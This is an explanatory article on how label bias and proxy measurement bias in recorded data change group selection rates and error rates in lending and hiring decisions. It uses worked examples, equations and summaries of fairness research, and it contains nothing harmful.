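# How label bias and proxy measurement bias change group disparities over repeated selection decisions

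## What is repeated selection, and what are label bias and proxy measurement bias?

In repeated selection, an organisation picks some people from a pool of applicants, records how those people turn out, and uses the records when it picks again. Banks select borrowers this way, employers select staff, universities select students, and judges select defendants for release before trial. In many of these settings, selection relies partly on a statistical model that converts what the organisation knows about an applicant into a score. People with high scores get the loan, the job or the place.

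The records can contain errors that affect one group of applicants more than another. Label bias is an error in the recorded outcomes, where the file lists members of one group as having defaulted or performed badly more often than they really did. Proxy measurement bias is an error in the inputs, where a feature used in place of something the organisation cares about, such as a credit score for the ability to repay, misstates that quantity differently for each group. Because one round's results become data for the next, either error can affect later decisions too. Below, A always means the advantaged group and B the disadvantaged group, even where the original papers use other letters.

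### One round, in lending and in hiring

A round is one full cycle from application to updated model. For a bank it goes like this:

1. People apply for loans. Each applicant either would repay or would not. That fact is the true outcome, and the bank does not know it.
2. The bank collects features: income, existing debts, address, a credit score.
3. A model combines the features into a score, usually an estimated probability of repayment.
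4. The bank compares the score with a cut-off, approves the people above it and declines the rest.
5. For each approved loan the bank waits, then writes down "repaid" or "defaulted". This entry is the recorded label, and it may differ from the true outcome.
6. The bank adds the new entries to its data and refits the model, and the next applicants face the updated version.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, derive the cut-off in step 4 for a firm that gains $u_+$ from each qualified person it accepts and loses $u_-$ on each unqualified one. The firm should accept anyone whose probability of being qualified exceeds $u_-/(u_+ + u_-)$. A bank that earns 10 on a good loan and loses 40 on a bad one should therefore lend only to applicants whose probability of repaying exceeds 80 per cent. It can still treat the groups unequally with the same cut-off for everyone if its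 estimated probabilities for group B are too low.

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, simulated a bank that runs one round per calendar quarter. The bank starts with an outcome on file for every applicant in the first quarter, which no real lender has. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) starts the round a step earlier, when the decision maker publishes the model, because who applies can depend on the model in force. This dependence is one example of a feedback loop, which is any path by which a decision changes the data, the model or the applicants of a later round.

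Hiring follows the same steps with vaguer measurements. The features are a CV, a test result and perhaps an interviewer's rating, and the number of vacancies often determines the cut-off. The recorded label tends to be a supervisor's review, which is one person's opinion of another and so more subjective than a record of loan repayment. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists such reviews among the common proxies for job performance.

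Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use a story to show that collecting more data does not fix label bias if the new labels come from the same source. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, and collecting more pictures of women reduces the problem. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that rates few women as suitable for a job, which was trained on people's ratings of past candidates. He collects many more ratings of women, but nothing changes. The smile detector had too few examples of women, while the hiring model had enough examples but the wrong labels, and the new ratings carried the same error.

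### Selection rates and error rates

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants the organisation selects, and the selection-rate gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. The false negative rate is the share of truly qualified people the organisation rejects, and the true positive rate is the share it selects. The false positive rate is the share of truly unqualified people it selects.

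Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan, and 600 in each group would repay it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 510 | 420 |
| Would repay, declined | 90 | 180 |
| Would default, approved | 80 | 60 |
| Would default, declined | 320 | 340 |
| Selection rate | 59% | 48% |
| False negative rate | 15% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15% |

The selection-rate gap is 11 percentage points, and the bank is twice as likely to deny a loan to a creditworthy member of B as to a creditworthy member of A. B also has a lower false positive rate because the same strictness leads the bank to approve a smaller share of B's uncreditworthy members.

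All these error rates use the true outcome, which Lee and colleagues know because they simulated the applicants. A real bank has only its recorded labels. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) warn in *Bias on Demand* that anyone who equalises error rates against a biased label can wrongly conclude that the model is fair and accurate.

### The loan the bank never made

The bank in the example could not fill in the table itself, because it doesn't know which of the 520 people it declined in group B would have repaid. Its records do not distinguish the 180 who would have repaid from the 340 who would not. The results it does have for group B look fine, since 420 of the 480 borrowers (87.5 per cent) repaid, slightly better than group A's 86 per cent. Such data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are visible only for the people who were selected.

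*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as $Y = ZY^*$, where $Y^*$ is the true outcome, $Z$ is 1 for a selected person and 0 for everyone else, and $Y$ is the recorded outcome. With a yes-or-no outcome, a zero in the data can mean either a borrower who defaulted or an applicant who was not given a loan. If the bank treats every zero as a default, group A's repayment rate appears to be 51 per cent and group B's 42 per cent. The true rate is 60 per cent in both groups, so the nine-point difference comes from the bank's own past decisions.

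Imputation means filling in missing outcomes with a guess or a model's prediction. Its crudest form is to count every declined applicant as a defaulter. Lee and colleagues single out this assumption as especially harmful to marginalised groups.

Leaving the declined applicants out does not solve the problem either. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal treatment among accepted people does not guarantee equal treatment among all applicants. For example, every qualified person in the accepted pool has, by definition, been accepted, so the true positive rate there is 100 per cent in both groups and the gap is always zero, while the real gap in the table above is 15 points. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on actual credit models showing that tests on approved applicants systematically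 misstate both accuracy and fairness for the full pool.

An outcome can be missing because it is hidden or because it never happened. A patient who never takes a test still either has the disease or doesn't, whereas a loan that a bank never made can't be repaid or defaulted on. Valdrighi and colleagues' framework covers both cases. In either case, the decision-maker can't look up the outcome afterwards. A bank can learn about such people only by exploration, which means selecting some applicants whom its current model would reject.

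Human decisions add a further complication. A judge deciding on bail may notice things in court that are not recorded in the data. Two defendants with identical data can then differ in ways that explain why the judge released one and detained the other, so the released defendant's behavior is a poor guide to what the detained one would have done.

A missing label and a wrong label are separate problems, though they often occur together. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes a university that wants students with high potential. The university sees semester grades only for the students it admitted, and those grades may understate the potential of one group.

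### The truth and the record, in equations

Baumann and colleagues wrote a small system of equations that generates artificial applicants with whatever mixture of faults the user wants, and Lee and colleagues took it over for their simulated bank. The system first creates the truth and then a distorted record of it. The truth is:

$$R = N_R - \beta_R^{h}\,G$$

$$Q \sim \text{Binomial}(K,\,p_Q), \qquad p_Q = \text{logistic}(-\alpha_{RQ}R + \beta_Q^{h}\,G)$$

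$$S = \alpha_R R - \alpha_Q Q - \beta_Y^{h}\,G + N_S$$

$$Y = 1 \text{ if } S > c, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$G$ is the group, 0 for a member of A and 1 for a member of B. Lee and colleagues use the letter $A$ for this variable. Their main text codes the minority as 0, but the equations in their appendix subtract points from the people coded 1, and the coding here follows the equations. $R$ stands for resources, which in the lending version means salary. $N_R$ is a random draw from a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that suits incomes. $Q$ is a whole number from 0 to $K$ for the part of the city where the person lives, and $p_Q$ is the probability used to draw it. The logistic function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The coefficient $\alpha_{RQ}$ sets how much a higher salary raises a person's chance of living in a low-numbered zone.

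$S$ is the true score, which determines whether the person would repay. It rises with salary at rate $\alpha_R$ and falls with the zone number at rate $\alpha_Q$, and $N_S$ is bell-shaped random variation. The true outcome $Y$ is 1 if the score is above the cut-off $c$ and 0 otherwise. Each $\beta$ with a superscript $h$ represents a real disadvantage for group B in salary, neighbourhood or the score itself.

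Then comes the record:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \beta_R^{m}\,G + N_{\tilde{R}}$$

$$\tilde{S} = S - \beta_Y^{m}\,G + N_{\tilde{S}}$$

$$\tilde{Y} = 1 \text{ if } \tilde{S} > c, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A tilde marks the recorded version of a quantity. The recorded salary $\tilde{R}$ is the true salary plus random noise $N_{\tilde{R}}$ that averages zero. For members of B, it is also lowered by a fixed amount $\beta_R^{m}$, which is the proxy measurement bias. The recorded score $\tilde{S}$ is likewise the true score plus zero-average noise $N_{\tilde{S}}$, lowered for members of B by a fixed amount $\beta_Y^{m}$, which is the label bias. The recorded label $\tilde{Y}$ is based on $\tilde{S}$. If both biases are zero, the recorded salary and score differ from the true ones only by noise.

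Suppose $\beta_Y^{m}$ is 2 and there is no noise. A member of B whose true score is 1 point above the cut-off then has a recorded score 1 point below it, so she is recorded as a defaulter although she repaid. Another member of B, whose true score is 3 points above the cut-off, still gets the right label. A label shift in this system therefore mislabels members of B who repaid and whose true scores are slightly above the cut-off, but not those with the highest scores.

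Liao and Naghizadeh model label bias differently. They take the probability that a member of B is qualified and multiply it by a constant below one, as if an earlier decision maker had failed to recognise a fixed share of B's qualified people, including strong candidates. They also consider the opposite error, in which unqualified members of A are labelled as qualified. It is not obvious which model fits a given bank or employer better. Errors caused by missed payment deadlines look more like a shift near the cut-off, while those made by a prejudiced reviewer look more like label flips that can affect anyone.

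Baumann and colleagues set $c$ at the average of the *recorded* score and use it for the true outcome as well. Increasing the label bias therefore also slightly changes who counts as truly qualified, which matters when reading results from this system. For example, if B makes up half the applicants, a label shift of 2 lowers the average by 1, and some people who used to count as truly unqualified now count as qualified.

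### Historical bias changes the truth

Historical bias is a difference between the groups in the true outcome or true features, produced by past injustice. Suresh and Guttag stress that it arises even when every measurement is perfect. If discrimination in the job market has lowered women's salaries, a bank that records those salaries accurately will correctly find that some women are riskier borrowers. In the equations, the $h$ coefficients represent this bias by lowering $R$ or $S$ before anyone records anything. The $m$ coefficients change only what is recorded about a person.

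Historical bias and proxy measurement bias can be very hard to tell apart in the data. Baumann and colleagues use the example of a gap in scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. The gap could reflect historical bias, where the test is accurate and unequal schooling has produced unequal skills. It could also reflect proxy measurement bias, where the skills are equal but the test mismeasures them. The average gap in scores could be identical in both cases.

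With outcomes it is worse. Substituting the true score into the equation for the recorded one gives

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha_R R - \alpha_Q Q - (\beta_Y^{h} + \beta_Y^{m})\,G + \text{noise}$$

The recorded labels show only the sum of the real disadvantage and the recording error. A total of 4 could be all real disadvantage, all recording error, or any mixture of the two, and the bank cannot find out which by collecting more labels of this kind. To separate them, it needs information from outside its records or an assumption.

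Rateike and colleagues explicitly assume that potential is spread equally across groups, so they treat any link between group and recorded label as label bias. This definition fails where historical bias has already changed the true outcomes, because a perfectly accurate label would then count as biased. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) offers a test that still works in this case. For a label that is a consequence of the true outcome, the test is whether people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a given label in both groups. If creditworthy members of B are listed as defaulters more often than creditworthy members of A, the label is biased, whatever the groups' overall repayment rates.

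### Two meanings of "proxy"

A proxy is a stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly, and the literature uses the word for stand-ins for both outcomes and inputs. Guerdan and colleagues, Mhasawade and colleagues, and Rateike and colleagues write about "proxy labels", which stand in for the outcome. Lee and colleagues use "proxy bias" for a distorted salary, which is an input. Label bias is error in an outcome proxy that differs by group, and proxy measurement bias is the same kind of error in an input proxy.

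| Setting | Outcome of interest | Its stand-in | Input of interest | Its stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Would repay on equal terms | Default on file | Ability to repay | Credit score |
| Hiring | Job performance | Supervisor's review | Skill | Test result |
| Health care | Need for care | Cost of care | Illness | Diagnoses on file |
| Criminal justice | Reoffending | Rearrest | Past offending | Past arrests |

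Arrests can be both an input to a model and the outcome it predicts. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes two hypothetical defendants who have made the same number of drug sales and pose the same risk. Police have arrested one of them more often because of his race, so a model that counts past arrests rates him as more dangerous. The error here is in an input, the arrest count. If the model also predicts new arrests, the same policing distorts the outcome as well.

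In a third usage, a "proxy" is a feature that reveals group membership, as a postcode may reveal race. Such a feature can be perfectly accurate. It raises its own problems, but they are not proxy measurement bias.

Even in lending, people disagree about whether the label is a stand-in for something else. Corbett-Davies and Goel hold that a failure to pay is exactly the event a lender wants to predict, while Guerdan and colleagues treat default as a stand-in for creditworthiness. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, bank clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so a man and a woman who each pay ten days late can end up with different records. Those records are correct labels if the bank wants to predict what its records will show, but they have label bias if it wants to predict who would repay under the same terms.

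It matters whether the error is in the labels or in a feature, because a model is trained to predict the labels. If the labels are right and the salaries in B's files are all too low by the same amount, a model that includes group membership can learn that members of B repay more often than their recorded salaries suggest, and adjust. If the labels are wrong, the data contain nothing to check them against. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore consider errors in features often manageable and label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. Over repeated rounds, it is less clear which bias is worse. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, one method of allowing for unseen outcomes brought selection rates together under label bias but drove them apart under proxy measurement bias.

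### A constant shift and extra noise

The equations for the record contain a shift that applies only to group B and noise that applies to everyone. B's records could also be *noisier* than A's, for instance because its members have shorter credit histories. B's labels would then be wrong more often, which counts as label bias even if the errors go both ways, but extra noise behaves differently from a shift.

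Consider two members of B, one with a true score 1 point above the cut-off and one 1 point below. A label shift that lowers scores by 2 points always records both as defaulters, the first wrongly. Noise alone, with a standard deviation of 2, gives each of them about a 31 per cent chance of the wrong label, which would hurt the first and help the second. A shift always lowers B's recorded success rate, but the effect of noise depends on where B's true scores lie. If most are below the cut-off, noise moves more people above it than below it, and B's recorded success rate rises.

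*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) suggests that label bias has received too little attention because people often assume that proxy labels differ from the truth only by random noise. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that in linear regression, which predicts numerical outcomes, label error unrelated to the inputs or the outcome does not bias the coefficients, while related error systematically distorts the predictions. Error in a yes-or-no label is always related to the outcome, because people who repaid can only be mislabeled as defaulters, and defaulters only as having repaid.

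Noise in an input does not average out even in the simple case. Suresh and Guttag write that purely random noise leaves a model's parameters correct, given enough data, but this is too generous where features are concerned. If a bank predicts $S$ by linear regression from recorded salary alone, the coefficient shrinks from its true value by the factor

$$\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(N_{\tilde{R}})}$$

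where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With as much noise as real variation in salary, the factor is one half, and no amount of extra data repairs it. Predicted scores then bunch around the average. If only B's salaries are noisy and the bank fits a separate model for each group, B's strongest applicants look ordinary and so do its weakest. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same bunching in a bank that ignores everything about its applicants except their postcode. When the group's average falls below the cut-off, nearly everyone in the group loses the loan, including people who would have repaid; when it falls above, nearly everyone gets one.

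## What does each bias do to group error rates in a single round?

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three score bands, with 100 people from each of two groups in every band. In both groups, 40 per cent of the people in the bottom band would repay a loan, 60 per cent in the middle band and 80 per cent in the top band. The lender approves every band whose recorded repayment rate exceeds 55 per cent, which is the break-even rate if a good loan earns 45 and a bad one loses 55. It once lent to everybody, so it has a recorded outcome for all 600 people, and the example does not yet involve selective labels.

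With correct records, the lender approves the middle and top bands of both groups. In each group, 180 people would repay, and the lender rejects the 40 of them in the bottom band, a false negative rate of 22 per cent. It approves 60 of the 120 who would default, a false positive rate of 50 per cent.

With label bias added, the lender's records wrongly list a fifth of B's repayments in each band as defaults, so B's recorded repayment rates are 32, 48 and 64 per cent. The middle band is now below the cut-off, so the lender approves only B's top band and rejects 100 of B's 180 repayers.

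With proxy measurement bias, the labels are correct again, but the file records B's top-band members in the middle band and its middle-band members in the bottom band, alongside those who belong there. B's file therefore has 200 people in the bottom band, 100 in the middle and none at the top. If the lender judges bands by group A's repayment rates, it approves B's recorded middle band, who are really B's top band, and rejects the rest of B. If it calculates B's rates separately, it finds that 80 per cent of the recorded middle band and 50 per cent of the recorded bottom band repay, and it makes the same decisions.

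| | Correct records | Label bias | Proxy measurement bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's repayment rates on file, bottom to top | 40%, 60%, 80% | 32%, 48%, 64% | 50%, 80%, nobody |
| Members of B approved | True middle and top bands | True top band | True top band |
| B's selection rate | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| B's false negative rate | 22% | 56% | 56% |
| B's false positive rate | 50% | 17% | 17% |

Group A's error rates stay at 22 and 50 per cent throughout. The same 100 members of B get loans under either bias, so nobody could tell which bias was at work from the approvals, or even from the true error rates. The two cases differ only once the loan results come in. In both, 80 of the 100 borrowers repay, but under label bias the lender records 64 repayments, which matters in later rounds like those Lee and colleagues simulate.

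The two biases match exactly here because of the numbers chosen. A bias changes a decision only if it moves an estimate across the cut-off. At a cut-off of 45 per cent, the label bias would do no harm, because B's middle band would still qualify with an estimate of 48 per cent. Under the proxy bias, a lender using A's rates would still reject that band. At a cut-off of 70 per cent, only the top band deserves a loan. The label bias would then exclude everyone in B, while the proxy bias would do so only if the lender relied on A's rates.

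### From bands to a continuous score

Liao and Naghizadeh analyze the general case of a lender or employer that gives each applicant a single score $x$. For group $g$, let $q_g$ be the share of people who are qualified, $f_g(x)$ the distribution of scores, and $p_g(x)$ the probability that someone with score $x$ is qualified. They assume that $p_g(x)$ always rises with $x$. They define the disadvantaged group as the one whose members are at most as likely to be qualified as members of the other group with the same score.

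To maximise profit, the lender sets each group's cut-off score $\theta_g$ where $p_g(\theta_g)$ equals $u_-/(u_+ + u_-)$, with $u_+$ its gain on a good applicant and $u_-$ its loss on a bad one. It estimates $p_B$ from its data. If the estimate is too low at the correct cut-off, the lender raises B's cut-off, leaves A's unchanged, and earns less. In the three-band example, it gives up the 500 it would have made on B's middle band, out of a possible 6,000 from both groups. The loss gets smaller as B's share of the applicants shrinks. Liao and Naghizadeh conclude that a lender with few applicants from B has little financial reason to clean up B's data.

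### Mislabelled repayers and the scores of qualified people

In this model, label bias multiplies B's probability of being qualified by a constant $k$, so $\hat{p}_B(x) = k\,p_B(x)$, where the hat marks an estimate from biased data. In the three-band example, $k$ is 0.8 in every band.

This kind of error leaves one part of the data intact. The number of people at each score does not change, because the error is only in the labels. The share of B with a "qualified" label falls from $q_B$ to $k\,q_B$. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of scores among people with that label is

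$$\hat{f}_B^1(x) = \frac{\hat{p}_B(x)\,f_B(x)}{\hat{q}_B} = \frac{k\,p_B(x)\,f_B(x)}{k\,q_B} = f_B^1(x)$$

If the records keep the same share of true repayers in every band, the distribution of repayers across the bands doesn't change. In the example, B has 180 true repayers, with 22, 33 and 44 per cent in the bottom, middle and top bands. The 144 still recorded as repayers number 32, 48 and 64 in those bands, which gives the same percentages.

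The people labelled "unqualified", however, now include 36 repayers, who have better scores on average than the 120 real defaulters. The real defaulters are spread 50, 33 and 17 per cent across the bands, but the labelled group is spread 44, 33 and 23 per cent.

A lender can therefore measure B's true positive rate correctly from the biased labels if it has labels for everyone. When only B's top band is approved, the rate calculated from these labels is 64 out of 144, or 44 per cent, which matches the actual rate. The calculated false positive rate is 23 per cent, but the actual rate is 17 per cent.

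### What happens under a fairness constraint

A fairness constraint is a condition that the lender's cut-offs must satisfy. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates in the two groups. Other constraints require equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, and equalised odds requires both. A lender can check a constraint only against its own data, so Liao and Naghizadeh ask which constraints still hold for the true population when the lender sets its cut-offs using biased data.

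For the label bias just described, they prove that demographic parity and equal true positive rates still hold but equal false positive rates do not. Demographic parity compares selection rates, which don't involve labels. True positive rates depend only on the scores of qualified people, which the error doesn't change, while false positive rates depend on the scores of unqualified people, which the error distorts.

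A constraint can survive and still leave people worse off. Under demographic parity, the best cut-offs satisfy

$$n_A\,p_A(\theta_A) + n_B\,p_B(\theta_B) = \frac{u_-}{u_+ + u_-}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the groups' shares of the applicants. The lender compares an *average* over the two groups with its usual bar, so underrating B raises the cut-off for both. In the three-band example, the lender must approve the middle band in both groups or in neither. Together the two middle bands show 60 and 48 repayments, an average of 54 per cent, so it approves neither. Selection rates are now equal, and so are the error rates, but the false negative rate is 56 per cent in *both* groups. The lender has closed the gap by turning away 60 creditworthy members of A, and B has gained nothing. Its own loss doubles to 1,000. Requiring equal true positive rates leads to the same decisions here.

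Liao and Naghizadeh see an upside in this link between the groups, because under a constraint both the lender and the members of A have more to gain from fixing B's data. They also show that when few members of B are qualified, a small label bias raises B's cut-off more under demographic parity than under equal true positive rates.

Recorded data mislead a lender that tries to equalise false positive rates. B's recorded rate is 23 per cent when only its top band gets loans. To match it, the lender approves A's top band and about 19 people from A's middle band. The recorded rates are then equal, but the true rates are 23 per cent for A and 17 per cent for B, and creditworthy members of A are more likely to get a loan than creditworthy members of B.

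The opposite label error records some unqualified members of A as qualified. It distorts the scores of qualified people but not those of unqualified people, so equal false positive rates still hold but equal true positive rates do not. Demographic parity holds under both kinds of label error.

### Errors in the score itself

Liao and Naghizadeh define a measurement error as one that makes the ratio of qualified to unqualified members of B look too low at every score. The labels and the overall share of qualified people stay correct. Whether a constraint survives depends on whose scores are wrong:

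| Error in the data | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of B labelled unqualified | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Unqualified members of A labelled qualified | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| Wrong scores for B's qualified people only | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| Wrong scores for B's unqualified people only | Fails | Survives | Fails |
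| Wrong scores for both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The entries for wrong scores describe what generally happens, but there can be exceptions. For example, B's cut-off can fall when the scores are wrong, which never happens under the label bias.

One limit on applying this analysis to a real lender is its definition of measurement error. Liao and Naghizadeh give the example of scores that are all too low by a fixed amount, but a lender that studied B's own records would find the reverse of what the definition describes. Someone with a recorded score of 600 and a true score of 620 is *more* likely to repay than someone with a true score of 600. In the three-band example, 80 per cent of people in B's recorded middle band repay, compared with 60 per cent in A's. The definition fits better if the lender learned from correct data how likely repayment is at each score, and then reads B's scores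 too low.

The proofs also assume that the lender learns its cut-offs from wrong scores and then applies them to correct ones, as if it had corrected its records in between. If group B's scores are still wrong in the same way when new people apply, the selection rate in the lender's records is the real selection rate, so equalising one equalises the other. The same is true of the true positive rate, as long as the labels are right.

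In the three-band example, equal selection rates would still leave B with higher error rates than A. To approve two-thirds of B, the lender has to take 100 of the 200 people in B's recorded bottom band, and it can't tell which of them belong in the middle band. If it picks at random, B's false negative rate is 28 per cent and its false positive rate is 58 per cent, compared with 22 and 50 per cent for A.

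### Tests on credit and income data

Liao and Naghizadeh tested the theory in 2022 by treating existing datasets as correct and adding errors to them. Their main case uses FICO scores, which are American credit scores from 300 to 850, with a repayment probability for each score and race. White borrowers (group A) make up 88 per cent of the sample and have a repayment rate of 76 per cent, while Black borrowers (group B) make up 12 per cent and have a rate of 34 per cent. Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the repayment probabilities for Black borrowers in the training data, used that data to choose cut-offs, and applied the cut-offs to the original data.

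Without a constraint, the lender stopped lending to Black applicants altogether at a fairly low level of label bias. Every constraint tested prevented this. Much of the result comes from the assumed cost of a default, which was ten times the gain from a good loan. The lender therefore needs a repayment probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the file records one in ten of B's repayments as a default, even a person who is certain to repay gets an estimate of 90 per cent and misses the cut-off. With the 55 per cent cut-off of the three-band example, the lender would exclude B entirely only if the file recorded more than about 31 per cent of repayments as defaults. Total exclusion is thus a danger mainly where defaults are expensive and lenders are strict, as they are in a good deal of ordinary lending.

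As the theory predicts, demographic parity and equal true positive rates held as the label bias grew, while the gap in false positive rates rose from under 1 percentage point to about 4. Equalised odds also seemed to hold on the FICO data, but it did not hold on other datasets.

With enough label bias, the lender that had to equalise false positive rates earned more than the one free to maximise profit. The unconstrained lender relied on its biased data and rejected all its creditworthy Black customers, while the constraint forced the other lender to keep some of them. At that level of bias, though, the constrained lender's false positive rates were no longer equal.

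Two further tests used standard research datasets with many features. The Adult dataset holds American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and women are group B. The German credit dataset classifies people as good or bad credit risks, and people under 30 are group B. Liao and Naghizadeh trained a logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability, and adjusted it to meet each constraint. They then fitted a straight line to the size of the constraint violation against the share of wrong labels. A slope near zero means the constraint held.

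| Constraint | Adult, B's qualified mislabelled | Adult, A's unqualified mislabelled | German, B's qualified mislabelled | German, A's unqualified mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | −0.007 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.187 | 0.003 |
| Equalised odds | 0.056 | 0.575 | 0.131 | 0.166 |

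Demographic parity holds in every case. The other rows mostly follow the theory, but the differences are a matter of degree. For example, when B's labels are wrong in the German data, true positive rates become slightly unequal, but less so than false positive rates. The one clear exception is the value of 0.007, where the theory predicts a failure. Liao and Naghizadeh attribute this to the dataset, which has few unqualified people over 30 and true positive rates that were already close to their maximum. On both datasets, a constrained model was sometimes more accurate on the correct labels than an unconstrained one, because the constraint kept it from fitting the wrong labels too closely.

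The measurement error experiment used 100,000 artificial applicants, 80 per cent of them in group A. Qualified people scored 70 on average and unqualified people 50. The experiment then lowered the average score of only group B's qualified people in the training data. As the theory predicts, equal false positive rates still held and the other two constraints failed. The equal true positive rate constraint was more sensitive to the error than demographic parity was, the reverse of the order under label bias. A lender that picks a constraint for its robustness therefore has to know which bias its data has, and a single round of decisions may not reveal that.

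All of these tests treat the original data as correct, which is doubtful for credit and income records. If the FICO repayment data already understate how often Black borrowers would repay, the tests add a second error to an existing one. Liao and Naghizadeh argue that the pattern would still hold if both errors are of the same type. That seems right for uniform label errors, since multiplying by two constants is the same as multiplying by one. Their argument doesn't cover cases where the two errors are of different types.

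### When the model knows who is in which group

The label bias created a gap between the groups in the three-band example because the lender used separate repayment rates for B. Suppose the law forbids the lender to use group membership, so it pools everyone in a band. Under the label bias, the pooled repayment rates are 36, 54 and 72 per cent. The middle band falls just below the 55 per cent cut-off, so creditworthy people in both groups lose their loans and there is no gap. If B made up less than about 42 per cent of the applicants, the middle band's pooled rate would stay above the cut-off and the wrong labels would not change any lending decisions.

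Under proxy measurement bias, a lender that knows the group can adjust for the shift only if applicants from different true bands are still recorded in different bands. In the original example, B's true bottom and middle bands were both recorded as the bottom band, so the lender could not separate them. If the file instead had a spare band below the bottom one, all of B's applicants could move down by one, and B's applicants in the recorded bottom band would all come from its true middle band. A lender that knows the group would see that 60 per cent of them repay, and would approve them. A lender that doesn't know the group would mix them with A's bottom band, see an average repayment rate of 50 per cent, and reject them.

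| Bias in B's records | Lender uses group membership? | A's false negative rate | B's false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Yes | 22% | 56% |
| Label bias | No | 56% | 56% |
| Shift down, bottom bands merge | Yes | 22% | 56% |
| Shift down, bottom bands merge | No | 22% | 56% |
| Shift down, spare band available | Yes | 22% | 22% |
| Shift down, spare band available | No | 22% | 56% |

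A model that uses group membership can learn a label bias in full, but it can also correct a constant shift in a feature. Hiding group membership from the model can therefore help when the labels are biased and do harm when a feature is shifted.

Hiding the group is also harder than deleting a column. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measure a model's bias by rewriting each application so that it reads as a man's or as a woman's, and comparing the two scores. They prove that, for label errors that depend only on group,

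$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_0 + (\text{gap in average label error}) \times \Delta$$

Here $\text{bias}_0$ is the bias of a model trained on correct labels, and $\Delta$ measures how much the rewriting changes the probability that the applicant is a man, given the model's inputs. $\Delta$ is zero if the inputs contain no information about gender, in which case the model inherits none of the label error, and one if they reveal gender perfectly, in which case it inherits all of it.

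They tested this on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. Treating those scores as the truth, they added an average of $b$ points to men's scores, subtracted the same average from women's, and trained a model on the result. The model had no gender field, but it received text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent text, of CVs, essays, letters and transcripts. These revealed gender almost completely, with a $\Delta$ of 0.912. At $b = 2.5$, the formula gives a model bias of about 3.9 points in favour of men. In a simulated class of the top-scoring fifth of applicants, the share of women fell to almost zero.

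The same study suggests that missing features, and not only biased labels, can cause a gap. With no added error, the model favoured *women* by 0.67 points. Islev and colleagues suspect that the embeddings missed something that mattered for admission and was correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a stand-in. The bias nearly vanished when they gave the model a broader set of features. They suggest that the same problem could explain why a well-known Amazon hiring model marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which people usually attribute to biased hiring records.

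Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, examined the role of group information across several datasets. They changed between 20 and 100 per cent of B's positive labels (the better result for the person) to negative in the training data, then tested the models on unaltered labels. They also measured how well the other features predict group membership, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

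| Dataset and groups | How well features reveal the group | Gap in true positive rates, no labels changed | 20% changed | 100% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, by gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, by gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German credit, by age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), by race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), by race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

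When the features reveal group membership, B's true positive rate falls while A's stays the same, so the gap widens. In the German, COMPAS and Folktables data, A's true positive rate falls too, as it does for the three-band lender that pools its applicants. A small gap in such data is therefore poor evidence that the labels are accurate. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features one at a time from the Adult and Folktables data, wrong labels had less and less effect on the gap.

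They also found that training on fewer people from B made little difference to the gap in most datasets. When a fifth of B's positive labels were wrong, in six of eight comparisons the gap was smaller if B was left out of the training data altogether than if it was included. Most of those differences were well within the variation between runs, so they are weak grounds for excluding a group. They fit Suresh and Guttag's example of a hiring model that could not be fixed by collecting more ratings.

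*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found the same split in mammograms. When the mislabeled group was a minority that the model could distinguish, the wrong labels mainly affected that group. They also affected the other groups when the model could not distinguish the mislabeled group, or when it could but that group was the majority. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a related effect in models that outline objects in images. As the label bias grew, the model's internal representations of the two groups moved further apart. Label bias may therefore make a model better at telling the groups apart.

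When the errors are in the features, however, hiding group membership from the model can cause disparities. The experiments in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) added random noise to every feature except group membership. When the model could not use group membership, the noise affected groups with different averages differently, even though everyone's features were equally noisy.

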